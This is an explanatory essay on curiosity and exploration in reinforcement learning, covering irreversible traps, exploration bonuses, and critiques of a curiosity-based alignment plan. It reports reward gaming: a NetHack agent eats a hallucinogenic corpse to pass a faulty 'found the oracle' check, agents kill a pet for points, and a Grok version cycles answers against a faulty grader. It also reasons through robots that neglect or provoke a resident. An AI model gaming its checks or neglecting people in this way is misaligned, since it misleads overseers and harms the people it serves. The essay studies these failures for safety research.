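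The agent itself can also suffer when a mistake is permanent. Baumann and colleagues describe a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery, minus 1 for each step. A direct route takes 10 steps but leads past a crowd of people, and each trip carries a 1% risk that one of them wrecks the robot for good. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route earns 89 points per trip on average and the safe one 80, so an agent that compares single trips takes the direct route. The chance of destruction within n trips is

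$$1-0.99^n$$

On the direct route, the robot's chance of being destroyed is 63% over 100 trips and 95% over 300. It would make an average of 99 deliveries before being destroyed, earning 8,910 points. On the safe route, it would pass that total on its 112th trip and keep earning points.

In *REVERSAL-BENCH*, Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) measured how learning agents fare without resets. They built simulated tasks with an adjustable setting that makes mistakes harder to undo but leaves a safe way to the goal. In one task, a robot arm pushed objects around a table, and the setting moved the goals towards the edge. The share of test runs that ended with the object permanently out of reach rose from 10% to 95% for agents without resets and stayed at zero for agents with them.

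Another version of the experiment had a shelf just below the table's edge, from which the arm could retrieve fallen objects. Objects fell just as often, but no run ended with one out of reach. This is good evidence that irreversibility caused the failures, rather than task difficulty. A score of zero would still mean little to the resident, because it measures only whether the agent can carry on, and a vase would have fallen onto the shelf as often as it fell off the table before.

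Shaik and Venkataraman write an agent's chance of avoiding permanent failure for t steps as a product, where ε<sub>τ</sub> is the risk at step τ:

$$\prod_{\tau=0}^{t-1}(1-\varepsilon_\tau)$$

If the risk always stays above some fixed level, the agent's chance of never failing shrinks to zero. That chance can stay above zero if the risk falls fast enough. For example, successive risks of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on leave a 50% chance of never failing, while risks of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on make failure certain in the long run. A cautious agent therefore has to reduce its experiments quickly, which may stop it from learning everything it needs.

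### An agent that has to try everything

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which, so no algorithm can guarantee a high reward. Theorists often avoid this problem by comparing the agent only with the best it could still do from its current position. An agent in Hell then counts as a success, because all its actions are equally good.

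Asymptotic optimality is a standard of this forgiving kind. Cohen and colleagues apply it to agents that might be in any computable environment, meaning one in which a program could calculate the probability of each observation and reward as precisely as anyone wanted. Nothing resets, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The value V is the discounted sum of future rewards, scaled so that a reward of 1 at every step has a value of 1. An agent with policy π is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment ν and with probability 1,

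$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t})-V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})\to 0$$

where h<sub>&lt;t</sub> is everything that has happened before step t. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over all steps so far goes to zero. An agent that set aside whole days for exploring, but ever more rarely, could meet the weak standard and fail the strong one, since the gap would open up again on each of those days.

Some agents meet these standards. The first known to meet the strong one was Inq, which Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) introduced in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*. Inq usually pursues its reward, but sometimes explores like a knowledge-seeking agent, and is more likely to do so when it expects to gain more information. Its probability of exploring goes to zero because it has only a finite amount to learn, but it never permanently stops exploring.

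The theorem on such agents needs one assumption about the true environment, called No Heaven. The agent's value must not approach 1, as it would if the agent could get nearly maximal rewards for ever. An agent in Heaven could safely stop exploring, since nothing could be better. The flat satisfies the assumption, because if the robot makes one delivery every 15 steps and γ is 0.99, its value never rises above about 0.07.

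Under this assumption, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent makes every event either happen or become inaccessible, with probability 1. An event becomes inaccessible unless recognisable opportunities for it keep coming up and, at each one, some fixed plan would bring it about with at least some minimum probability. The paper's title, about curiosity and the cat, refers to the agent's own destruction, but the event can also be the vase breaking or the resident falling down the stairs.

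The proof rests on Cohen and colleagues' "try everything" lemma: whenever an opportunity keeps recurring, the agent carries out every computable plan at that opportunity infinitely often. Suppose, for contradiction, that the robot drops the vase onto a cushion five times and then never again, although it could. Consider a second computable environment, identical except that a sixth drop leads to maximal rewards for ever. Since the robot never makes the sixth drop, it has the same experiences in both environments and behaves the same way. In the second environment, though, the best possible value at each opportunity is 1, while the robot's value stays below 1 by a margin that never closes. The robot therefore isn't asymptotically optimal there, which contradicts the assumption that it is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment.

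If each attempt causes the event with a probability of at least p, the chance that n attempts all fail to cause it is at most (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. For a 1% risk, as with the robot in the crowd, this bound is about 5% after 300 attempts. By the lemma, n grows without limit, so the bound approaches zero, which proves the theorem. Nearly the same result holds for weakly optimal agents, but it covers only events whose opportunities take up a lasting share of the agent's time.

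Theorists already knew that agents guaranteed to have sublinear regret fall into traps. Sublinear regret means that an agent's average loss, relative to the best policy followed from the start, goes to zero. Cohen and colleagues show that agents fall into traps even under the much weaker requirement that they eventually do as well as they still can.

They also ran approximate versions of Inq and two weakly optimal agents on a 10 by 10 grid. Each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap, which gave an agent a reward of −30 at every step after it fell in. The agents explored until they fell into a trap. Another agent left exploration to a mentor who knew where the traps were, and it avoided them.

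### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem puts no limit on how long an accident might take to happen. Suppose the robot takes a 1% risk with probability 1/t at step t, which still adds up to infinitely many attempts. After a million steps, it will have made about 14 attempts on average. It would need around 10<sup>130</sup> steps to average 300. A real agent may explore much faster, as the ones on the grid did, but an engineer can't use the theorem alone to predict whether an accident is likely this year.

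"Inaccessible" also covers a wide range of outcomes. If the resident gives the vase to her sister, the robot can no longer break it, so the theorem holds even though nobody is worse off. Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" if it can no longer cause its own destruction, because they think an advanced agent could lose that ability only by losing much of its power. That seems plausible for the ability to cause its own destruction, but less so for the ability to break a particular vase.

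The most serious limitation is the class of environments, because the proof depends on a world in which the sixth drop opens the gates of Heaven. Hardly anyone would want a robot to take that possibility seriously. One of the researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, though it bothered him that he might be missing out, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out.

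A reader commenting on the forum post *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* objected that people can do well without exploring so exhaustively, because they know the laws of physics won't change tomorrow. The post's author, one of the researchers behind the theorem, replied that people are only "pretty sure" of this, and that under more realistic kinds of uncertainty an agent must still either give up knowledge or risk destruction. The reader is right that the theorem does not apply to an agent that has to do well only in plausible worlds. But the author's more general point still holds, because Heaven or Hell needs only two environments, and neither has to be strange.

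### A Bayesian agent that stops exploring

The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that accepts it may never find out. A Bayes-optimal agent maximises its expected reward across the environments it considers possible, weighting each by how likely it thinks that environment is. AIXI, the ideal reward-seeker, is Bayes-optimal. It isn't asymptotically optimal, and it may stop exploring altogether. Cohen and colleagues give a small example that is easy to adapt to the flat.

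Suppose the robot can sweep the floor for a reward of 1/2 per step or press an unfamiliar button. Pressing the button gives a reward of 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from then on, or it always gives 0. The robot assigns probability 1/2 to the button never giving a reward and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each starting step i = 0, 1, 2, …, so step 0 has probability 1/4. Its discount factor γ is 0.9.

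If it always sweeps, its value is 0.5. If it presses once at step 0, it has a 1/4 chance of finding that the button already pays, and can then go on pressing it for a value of 1. Otherwise, it loses one step and returns to sweeping. The value of this plan is

$$0.25\times 1+0.75\times 0.9\times 0.5=0.5875$$

so some early exploration is worthwhile. Now suppose the robot presses the button at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every starting step up to 100, and the probability that the button never pays rises to 102/103. Even if another press were certain to bring a value of 1 in all the remaining cases, its value would be at most

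$$\tfrac{102}{103}\times 0.45+\tfrac{1}{103}\times 1\approx 0.455$$

This is less than 0.5, so the robot never presses the button again. If the button starts giving reward at step 101, the robot will keep sweeping and get half the reward it could have had.

By the same calculation, a failed press at step 9 would already have been enough to stop the robot. For a more patient robot with a γ of 0.99, the bound rules out further presses only after a failure at step 99 or later, because one lost step matters less to it.

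When a reader of the forum post asked why the researchers did not recommend Bayes-optimality, the author replied that how a Bayesian agent explores depends entirely on its prior (the beliefs it starts with), and that almost any policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior. Such an agent balances learning and safety better than an asymptotically optimal one, but it does not necessarily find the right balance.

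The agent also weighs only the penalties that its reward includes. The robot gives up on the button because it loses half a point with each failed press. If failed presses carried no penalty, any chance of a reward, however small, would justify another press. A delivery robot waiting for its next parcel is in nearly that position with a vase, since dropping it would not reduce the robot's reward.

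## When exploration displaces the task

A Bayes-optimal robot explores only as long as it expects to gain task reward from what it finds. An exploration bonus gives it a separate reason to explore, and if the bonus is large enough, the best policy for the combined reward never does the task.

### The television against the parcel

Suppose that delivering the parcel now pays 10 and ends the episode, while each press of the television's button gives the robot 8 bits of surprise, worth 8β. The resident is standing beside the button, so the robot can hand over the parcel at once or press first. If it presses n times and then delivers, its return with a γ of 0.99 is

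$$8\beta\,\frac{1-0.99^n}{1-0.99}+0.99^n\times 10 \;=\; 800\beta+0.99^n\,(10-800\beta)$$

When 800β is less than 10, which means β is below 0.0125, the bracket is positive and the return is highest at n = 0, so the robot delivers immediately. Above that threshold, every further press raises the return, so the robot never delivers. At β = 0.0125, a press earns 0.1, which is exactly what the robot loses by delaying a reward of 10 by one step. With a constant bonus, there is no β at which watching for a while and then delivering is strictly better than both delivering immediately and never delivering.

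The threshold depends on details that have little to do with television. If the resident is 15 steps away, the delivery is worth only 8.6 at the start and the threshold falls to about 0.0108. A more patient robot is easier to distract because it discounts later rewards less. With a γ of 0.999, the threshold is 0.00125. The most important detail is that delivering ends the episode. If the robot could go back to the television afterward, it would give up only one press by delivering, and it would deliver first for any β below 1.25.

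Savinov and Lillicrap call this kind of behaviour procrastination. The word fits better when the bonus fades, because a procrastinator usually does the job in the end. Suppose the nth press earns 8β/√n. The robot should keep pressing while this is more than the 0.1 it loses by waiting, which means while n is less than (80β)<sup>2</sup>. It presses 15 times before delivering the parcel if β is 0.05, and 1,599 times if β is 0.5. At one press a second, the resident waits 15 seconds in the first case and 27 minutes in the second.

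The discounted return is almost the same whether the robot delivers the parcel after a long delay or never delivers it, because a reward of 10 that arrives after 1,599 steps is worth about a millionth of a point at the start. The difference would probably matter to the resident, unless the delay made the parcel useless.

A fading bonus can also do permanent damage if the robot is still learning. The robot may spend its training in front of the television and never find the bedroom, and once the bonus has gone it has no reason to look. The best policy is still to deliver, but the robot hasn't learned it.

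### Bonuses across sixty games

Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, measured how often bonuses help. They added pseudo-counts, ICM or RND as a bonus to the Rainbow agent and compared each version with ε-greedy exploration. Following the usual practice, they tuned each method on *Montezuma's Revenge*, then trained it on 60 Atari games for 200 million frames each.

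On *Montezuma's Revenge*, pseudo-counts and RND averaged close to 5,000 points, far more than ε-greedy. This success did not carry over even to the six other games that researchers class as hard to explore because rewards are sparse. There, ε-greedy did about as well as every bonus, and on *Gravitar* it did clearly better. Over all 60 games, the bonuses raised some scores and lowered others by roughly equal amounts. A few average scores after 50 million frames give an idea of how uneven the effects were:

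| Game | ε-greedy | Pseudo-counts | RND | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 553 | 2,550 | 2,790 | 1,161 |
| *Seaquest* | 4,916 | 19,228 | 5,037 | 3,331 |
| *Gravitar* | 1,148 | 636 | 991 | 951 |
| *Chopper Command* | 6,438 | 6,505 | 2,087 | 5,840 |
| *Robotank* | 62 | 5 | 62 | 61 |

Tuning on *Montezuma's Revenge* might have made the agents too exploratory for easier games, so Taïga and colleagues tuned pseudo-counts and RND again on five other games. Scores on those five rose, but the overall pattern of results stayed the same. They also extended training to a billion frames on the hard games and some easier ones. Among the hard games, the extra training helped only RND on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

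These scores don't show what the agents were doing when they lost points, so displacement is only one possible explanation. Another is that Rainbow needed the bonus less, because it stores its experiences and replays the instructive ones more often, which lets it learn from a rare success without a bonus for repeating it. But there is some evidence that the bonus itself was part of the problem. The most consistent improvements in the study came from NoisyNets, a method that explores by adding random noise to the agent's network and leaves the reward unchanged. An earlier version of the study, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019), attributes this to NoisyNets pursuing the true reward instead of a proxy.

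Choosing β more carefully helps only up to a point. *Temporal Difference Uncertainties as a Signal for Exploration* (2020) tried weights of 0.1, 1 and 2 for a different bonus. Larger weights improved results on hard-exploration games but worsened them on games with frequent rewards, so no single weight suited both. Researchers also don't always know why a bonus fails. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent with one such bonus settling on a poor policy in *Q\*bert*, and notes that the exact reasons for performance in games like these are hard to discern.

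### Agents that play well without a score

Other results suggest that seeking novelty often produces progress on the task, so a curiosity bonus may not displace it very much. In a large-scale study, Burda and colleagues trained agents on 48 Atari games with curiosity as the only reward and used the game score just for evaluation. Agents with ICM's features outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of the games. In *Super Mario Bros.*, a curious agent trained on 2,048 copies of the game at once discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. Burda and colleagues also report that an agent trained only on the RND bonus consistently found more than half of the rooms in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

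Burda and colleagues point out that game designers arrange their games so that a player who looks for something new also makes progress and raises the score. They compare designers to architects, urban planners and gardeners. An architect may well have designed a flat to lead people from the front door to the kitchen, but not to make a robot that seeks novelty deliver parcels. Even in games, the link between novelty and score sometimes fails. In *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, the curious agents did worse than random play.

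Still, a curiosity bonus can help with the task. When the study's researchers added curiosity, with a weight of 0.01, to the game reward in five Atari games with sparse rewards, the agents scored higher in four of them than with the game reward alone. Whether the bonus helps depends on how much seeking novelty also advances the task, which designers often can't tell in advance.

### Bonuses that cannot change the best policy

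Designers can avoid relying on this agreement by restricting the form of the bonus. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions to a reward are safe. The designer attaches a number Φ(s), called the potential, to every state. A move from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Suppose the hall has a potential of 0 and the kitchen a potential of 1. A robot that steps from the hall into the kitchen gains 0.99. If it steps back, it loses 1, which counts as 0.99 because it comes one step later. The round trip earns exactly nothing. The same cancellation happens over any longer path, provided the potential is bounded and is zero wherever an episode ends, so the total is

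$$\sum_t \gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1})=-\Phi(s_0)$$

This depends only on the starting state, so it shifts the return of every policy by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal, unless one assumes more about the environment. The television bonus is of this other kind because the robot can press the button until the original picture comes back and keep all the reward it has earned.

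A good potential speeds up learning by guiding the agent toward the goal. The distance to the goal is a natural choice, and Ng and colleagues give a method for turning such distances into potentials. But this requires knowing where the goal is, and designers usually add an exploration bonus because they don't know. A novelty bonus also depends on the agent's history, not just on its current state.

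*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) extends the idea to potentials that depend on any variables, and gives methods for converting any intrinsic reward into this form without changing the set of optimal policies. A simple scheme makes this plausible. The agent could receive its bonus at every step as usual, then lose the total on the last step of the episode, increased to make up for the discounting. If the robot had earned 0.4 a step from 100 presses and then delivered the parcel, it would lose about 69 points. The bonuses would add nothing to its overall return, but they could still have guided its learning.

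The guarantee covers tasks that come in episodes. In the flat, delivering the parcel ends the episode, so a robot that watches television forever never loses the reward it earned by watching. A time limit on each episode would remove this loophole, but the conversion would still protect only the task. The best policy for the delivery reward was to push past the vase, and it would remain so because the conversion leaves the best policy unchanged.

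### Separate policies and an adjustable bonus

Another approach is to train one policy to explore and another to do the task. The exploring policy maximises the sum of the two rewards and collects experience. The task policy learns from this experience but counts only the task reward. After training, the designers discard the exploring policy. This works if the exploring policy visits the places the task policy needs data about, but one that spends its time at the television collects very little data about the bedroom.

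Separ estimates of value are not enough if the agent keeps a single policy. Because returns are sums, an agent can estimate its future task reward and its future bonus separately and add them, which makes it easy to use a different discount factor for each. But the task estimate is then an estimate of how much task reward the combined policy will earn. For a robot that watches television forever, that estimate is zero everywhere, so switching off the bonus estimate would not send the robot to the bedroom, and it would have to learn the task from scratch.

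Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, use two policies in a different way. Their method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization or EIPO, maximises the combined reward subject to a constraint: the combined policy must earn as much task reward as the best policy for the task alone. The agent can't know what the best policy would earn, so a second policy, trained on task reward only, stands in for it. A multiplier α, which can't go below zero, enforces the constraint by changing the reward at each step to

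$$r=(1+\alpha)\,e+\beta i$$

From time to time, the algorithm compares the task reward of the two policies and changes α in proportion to the difference. Suppose β is 0.05, so the television is worth 40 in total and the delivery 10. The combined policy watches television and earns no task reward, while the task policy earns 10. If α starts at zero and rises by a tenth of the difference at each update, it reaches 4 after four updates. The delivery is then worth 50, more than the television's 40, so the robot delivers. If neither policy had found the resident yet, the difference would be zero, α would not change, and the bonus would keep the robot exploring.

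Chen and colleagues tested this in a small grid with a version of the noisy-TV problem. A spot at the top gave a reward of 1 for every step the agent spent there, and red dots appeared randomly along a corridor at the bottom. The dots kept RND's bonus high, and the RND agent did worse than an agent with no bonus. EIPO did better than both. Its α fell during the first 500,000 steps, as the agent searched, and rose after about a million, once the agent had found the goal.

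In 61 Atari games, RND had a 0.49 chance of scoring higher than PPO without a bonus, while EIPO with RND's bonus had a 0.65 chance. EIPO also had a 0.59 chance of scoring higher than a version of RND whose bonus faded on a fixed schedule, possibly because the right schedule differs between games. In most games α rose over time, but in *Carnival* it fell late in training and the score jumped.

A version with separate policies did no better than a slightly improved RND when both were compared with plain PPO. It did very badly on the games where RND had an advantage, with an average score relative to PPO's of 1.5, compared with 385 for RND and 436 for EIPO. The confidence intervals for RND and EIPO run from about 100 to more than 750, so these games don't show which of the two is better. The results do suggest that keeping separate policies close to each other, as this version did, can suppress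 useful exploration.

EIPO's two policies learn from each other's experience, which works only while they behave similarly. The method was also less consistent with ICM's bonus than with RND's. In the flat, if two routes deliver the parcel equally well, the constraint doesn't favour either, so the agent chooses by the bonus, which may be higher on the route where something breaks.

### When two harmless rewards add up to a trick

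The remedies so far assume that the task reward is right and the bonus is the problem. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) found a case in which the bonus helped an agent exploit a mistake in the task reward. They trained agents to play *NetHack*, a game of exploration and combat in a dungeon that is different every time. The agents' intrinsic reward came from a large language model, Llama 2, which read pairs of short game messages, such as "The door opens", and chose the one that better indicated good play. A second network learned to turn these choices into a reward for each message, and this reward shrank when the message came up repeatedly in the same game.

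This reward, based on a language model's preferences, captured a good deal of common sense. Agents trained on it alone scored higher in the game than agents trained on the score itself. They also killed the pet that accompanies the player less often, in 33% of games, although this figure varied widely between runs. Agents trained on the score killed it in 99% of games because killing it brings points.

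The shrinking was essential. Without it, the language model's reward kept encouraging the agent to try out armour and weapons, which it had no actions for using in this version of the game, and the agent got stuck in endless loops. This is another case of permanent displacement, caused this time by a reward that encouraged sensible actions the agent couldn't take.

In the Oracle task, the agent had to find a character called the oracle, who lives more than five levels down, for a reward of 50. With the two rewards combined, the agent succeeded in about 30% of games, where earlier methods had made no meaningful progress without human demonstrations. But it almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mould, killed it and ate the corpse, which causes hallucinations. It then approached some other monster without attacking and waited until it hallucinated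 that the monster was the oracle. The test for success was based only on how the nearby character appeared, so the task counted as complete.

Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", in which two rewards that each lead to aligned behaviour separately produce misaligned behaviour together. The evidence for aligned behaviour under each reward alone is weaker than the evidence for misaligned behaviour under both. An agent trained on the task reward alone didn't discover the trick, but it didn't find the oracle either, so it may have behaved well only because it was incompetent. The intrinsic reward alone taught the agent to survive and fight but gave it no particular reason to hallucinate an oracle, while the combined rewards gave it both the skills and a reason.

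Lowering β would not obviously have fixed this, since the task reward already had a hundred times the weight of the intrinsic reward. EIPO would not have detected the problem, because the agent was earning plenty of task reward. It did help to correct the check so that success counted only if the agent was not hallucinating. The agent then still solved the task with the combined rewards, although less often. Slightly rewording the language model's prompt also led the agent to go down the dungeon to look for the real oracle, even with the faulty check in place. This is not very reassuring, because the two prompts meant nearly the same thing and nobody could have predicted from reading them which one would produce the trick.

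### Curiosity in language-model agents

In *Motif*, the language model supplied the reward and a smaller network played the game. In many newer agents, a language model acts directly, by writing commands and reading the results. Some researchers have added curiosity bonuses to the training of language models. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) discusses two such methods from 2025, Curiosity-Driven Exploration (CDE) and CoVo. Both reward perplexity, which measures how improbable a text was according to the model that wrote it. If the model gave each word a probability of one in four, the perplexity is 4. CoVo combines this bonus with a reward for consistent reasoning.

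Amayuelas and colleagues object that these bonuses reward the wrong thing. A classical curious agent predicts how its surroundings will respond and tries to improve its predictions, while perplexity concerns only the model's own words. The bonus can encourage more varied answers, which they agree is useful, but it gives the model no reason to learn about the world. Like the television, improbable text is also a source of reward that is always available. Gibberish is more improbable than most text, so a large enough weight on perplexity could displace correct answers, just as a large β displaces the delivery.

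Most language-model agents have no such bonus while they work, and they may have the opposite problem. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, tested this by planting complete solutions where agents would come across them. In two benchmarks, one of command-line tasks and one of software repairs, the solution was a file called solution.sh in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday digital tasks such as managing email, it was a command whose documentation stated that it "returns the complete solution to this task". The researchers tested three language models and counted how often the agents saw the solution and how often they opened, ran or called it:

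| Benchmark | Saw the solution | Used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld (everyday tasks) | over 90% | at most 6% |

One of the models, gpt-oss-120b, saw the AppWorld documentation in 97.5% of its runs but called the command in 0.5%. It could have benefited from the solution, since it completed only 40.5% of these tasks without the planted command.

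The agents' reasoning budget and tools strongly affected how often they used the solutions they had seen. On Terminal-Bench, when gpt-oss-120b had seen a solution, it used it 18% of the time with a low reasoning budget and 46% with a high one. On software repairs, agents with only a command line used the solutions about twice as often as agents that also had a file-editing tool, though they completed fewer tasks. Asking agents to explore before acting raised their success on the unmodified benchmarks by an average of 2.6 percentage points.

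Training also mattered. Engländer and colleagues compared a model trained on AppWorld tasks with one trained on a broader range of command-line tasks. The AppWorld model completed more AppWorld tasks on a single attempt, 44% against 35%, but used the planted solution less often. With ten attempts at each task, it completed 66% against the other model's 69%, which suggests that it kept trying the same few approaches.

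Engländer and colleagues conclude that the agents lack "environmental curiosity", the ability to recognise and investigate unexpected but relevant information. This fits the figures, but an agent may also leave a file called solution.sh alone because using it looks like cheating. The effect of the reasoning budget is consistent with both explanations, because an agent with more time to think could notice more or justify cheating to itself. The models also date from 2025, and stronger ones may behave differently. The improvement on the unmodified benchmarks is better evidence that the agents were exploring too little, because those tasks contained no planted solution.

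Amayuelas and colleagues cite this study to support a broader claim that current language-model agents explore "stochastically" rather than curiously. Raising the randomness of a model's output, or generating many answers and keeping the best, changes the output but not the model's predictions about its environment. They would call an agent "curious" only if it predicts how its environment will respond, improves these predictions as it works, chooses actions partly for what it expects to learn, and retains the improvement afterwards. An agent with open-ended curiosity would also choose its own questions.

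Amayuelas and colleagues accept that a language model may satisfy the first two conditions by learning as it works, because everything it reads becomes part of the input for its next prediction. But they argue that such an agent still chooses its actions for the sake of the task, not for what they would teach it, and that it loses what it has learned when the text drops out of its input. This is partly a dispute about a word, but they propose a useful test that doesn't depend on it. When several actions are about equally good for the task, a curious agent should prefer the most informative one, and this preference should disappear when researchers remove its intrinsic reward.

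An agent that fails this test is at little risk from the noisy-television problem, at least in its classical form, because it has no bonus and so no β to set too high. The risk returns if researchers build the kind of agent Amayuelas and colleagues describe, since choosing actions for what it can learn from them can compete with the agent's task. They list how to weigh the intrinsic reward against the task reward among the unsolved problems, and mention that this may be harder for agents that act through open-ended language and tools.

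Exploring too little can also cause problems for the people nearby. Engländer and colleagues argue that agents that ignore information labelled as the solution are unlikely to use subtler clues. A household robot run by such a model might pass the television without being distracted, then read a request for quiet on the bedroom door and carry on with its delivery.

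## Neglect of people and the claim that a curious machine would protect them

A sign asking for quiet on a resident's bedroom door changes a robot's behavior only if her sleep affects the robot's reward. If none of her interests affect the reward, the robot neglects her, and this neglect can take different forms. The objective may leave her out. The robot may treat her as noise, or as a source of data to watch or provoke. It may also leave her in difficulty because helping her earns no reward.

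Elon Musk has argued since 2023 that a curious superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) would keep humanity around because humanity is interesting. Whether such an AI would stop neglecting people or only neglect them in a different way depends on what its curiosity rewards.

### Four forms of neglect

Any of the drives can leave the resident out of the objective, and so can a task reward. Suppose she leans on a chair when she gets out of bed. A robot with a novelty bonus moves the chair to the balcony, which gives it new states to visit, and its reward is the same whether or not she has anything to lean on. If the robot's table of states includes her position, "resident on the floor" has a count of zero, so her fall would earn the robot a bonus. This example is an inference from the formula. In the closest observed case, the *NetHack* agents killed their own pet for points.

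The methods that best resist the noisy-TV problem are the most likely to treat a person as noise. Suppose a woman falls in the hall near a robot and calls out at irregular intervals. Her calls do not help the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) identify the robot's last action, so the reward may be the same as in silence. An aleatoric mapping agent detects the calls but subtracts from its reward the prediction error it expects them to cause. Her movements are also noise to a robot rewarded for empowerment, because they reduce its control over where it goes.

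ICM's designers partly intended this kind of filtering, but the noise in the experiments came from random pixels, photographs and numbers. The experiments didn't include a person calling for help, so the claim that the filter would remove such a person is an inference.

Robots rewarded for surprise or information gain tend to treat a resident as a source of data. Suppose a robot hides her glasses every night and watches where she looks first, and she is equally likely to try any of eight places. A robot rewarded for surprise receives 3 bits every morning it does this. A robot rewarded for information gain receives about 0.52 bits on the first morning and 0.05 on the hundredth, so it eventually has little incentive to keep hiding the glasses, but it can then start hiding her keys. Experiments have repeatedly shown that agents stay near things they cannot predict, such as televisions, flickering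 walls and a doorway with unreliable controls. That a robot would provoke a resident in this way is an inference from such results, but a small one, because a resident looking for her glasses is also hard to predict.

A robot can leave her in difficulty without being attracted to her. Suppose the bathroom door jams with her inside and the robot could push it open. It has opened that door many times, so it would learn nothing by doing so again. A novelty bonus may even favour leaving her there, because the robot has seen her in bed more often than it has seen her spend six hours in the bathroom. A robot that seeks empowerment would lose some control in the hall by letting her out, because she could get in its way. The delivery robot would open the door if it had a parcel for her and no other way to hand it over, but it would have no reason to help her again after that. Researchers have measured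 this form of neglect more directly than the others, in simulations where an assistant left a bystander frozen or trapped.

### Musk's argument

Musk founded the AI company xAI in 2023 and explained its approach to safety in a live discussion on Twitter that July. Shin (2023), in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*, quotes him as saying that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking". His reasoning comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

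1. Developers can make a powerful AI curious above all else.
2. Humanity is more interesting than its absence.
3. A curious AI preserves what interests it.
4. Such an AI would therefore be "pro-humanity".

For the second premise, Musk thought that the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system combined were probably less interesting than humanity. Scott Alexander's detailed reply, Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), quotes Musk's reasons for not programming morality instead. Musk argued that somebody would have to decide whose morality to program, and that an AI trained to be good might flip into its opposite. He called curiosity "the best thing I can come up with" for safety, so he was not offering a guarantee.

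On a podcast in late 2025, Musk extended the idea by naming "truth and beauty and curiosity" as the three most important things for AI, according to Newsio's *Elon Musk lists his three most important ingredients for AI* (2025). He values truth because he thinks an AI that has to believe falsehoods will reach bad conclusions. Soap Central's *Elon Musk lists the "three most important" things for AI* paraphrases him as saying that curiosity means learning more about the nature of reality, which would help the AI support humanity. He called some appreciation of beauty important but gave no comparable reason for it.

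In *Elon Musk*, a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Musk gave a fuller version of the argument. He said that an AI that wants to understand the universe has to be curious and has to exist, so it should want intelligence to spread and last. It would also want to find out where humanity is going, and would therefore help humanity to continue. Musk did not expect people to stay in charge of something vastly more intelligent than themselves. *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* (Landymore, 2026) reports, citing *The Information*, that in August he told employees of a company he had just bought that uncontrollable AI was inevitable. If he is right that AI will be uncontrollable, people's safety depends entirely on what the AI wants.

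### Training an AI to be curious

Researchers can write a curiosity reward, and agents trained on one explore. But Musk's argument includes no formula, and the existing formulas lead to different behaviour. In front of the television, an agent rewarded for surprise keeps pressing the button, while an agent rewarded for information gain eventually leaves. His premise also concerns what an AI will pursue once it is far more capable than it was in training, which is harder to control than the reward.

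Alexander explains the difficulty with an AI that developers reward for every action that looks curious. It uncovers Mayan cities in the jungles of Guatemala, sends probes to the icy moons of Neptune and passes every test of curiosity. Several goals would produce the same behaviour, and training cannot tell them apart:

- The AI might want to know the nature and position of every atom in the solar system. Once it was powerful enough, it could achieve this most surely by emptying the solar system.
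- It might be curious only about things that already exist. It could then stop people from having children, who would just make the world more complicated.
- It might seek complexity as information theory defines it. People are more complex than moon rocks, but random noise is more complex than people.

The preference for noise is the noisy-TV problem on a much larger scale. It is a serious worry for an AI that seeks surprise, but an ideal information-gain agent would not have this preference, so choosing the curiosity formula carefully might remove it. The other two possibilities are harder to rule out because they arise even when the developers know exactly which kind of curiosity they want.

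Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the same kind of objection to truth-seeking in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that "Nobody knows how to engineer exact desires into AI", and give the example of xAI's chatbot, Grok. xAI instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and it called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. This is good evidence that an instruction can have effects its writers did not want, but weaker evidence about a curiosity reward, because xAI had changed Grok's instructions and had not trained it to be curious.

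In a more relevant case, Musk read the training records of a new version of Grok and found that the grading program had marked some correct answers wrong, according to 快科技's *马斯克：AI正被“枪指着头”逼着回答问题* (2026), a Chinese news report. The model then tried one answer after another to find one that would pass. Musk told the story because he worries that developers mistreat AI, but it also counts against his first premise. His company wanted to reward truth, but on those questions it rewarded agreement with a faulty grader. A grader for curiosity could make similar mistakes, and an AI might then learn to produce whatever the grader scored as curiosity.

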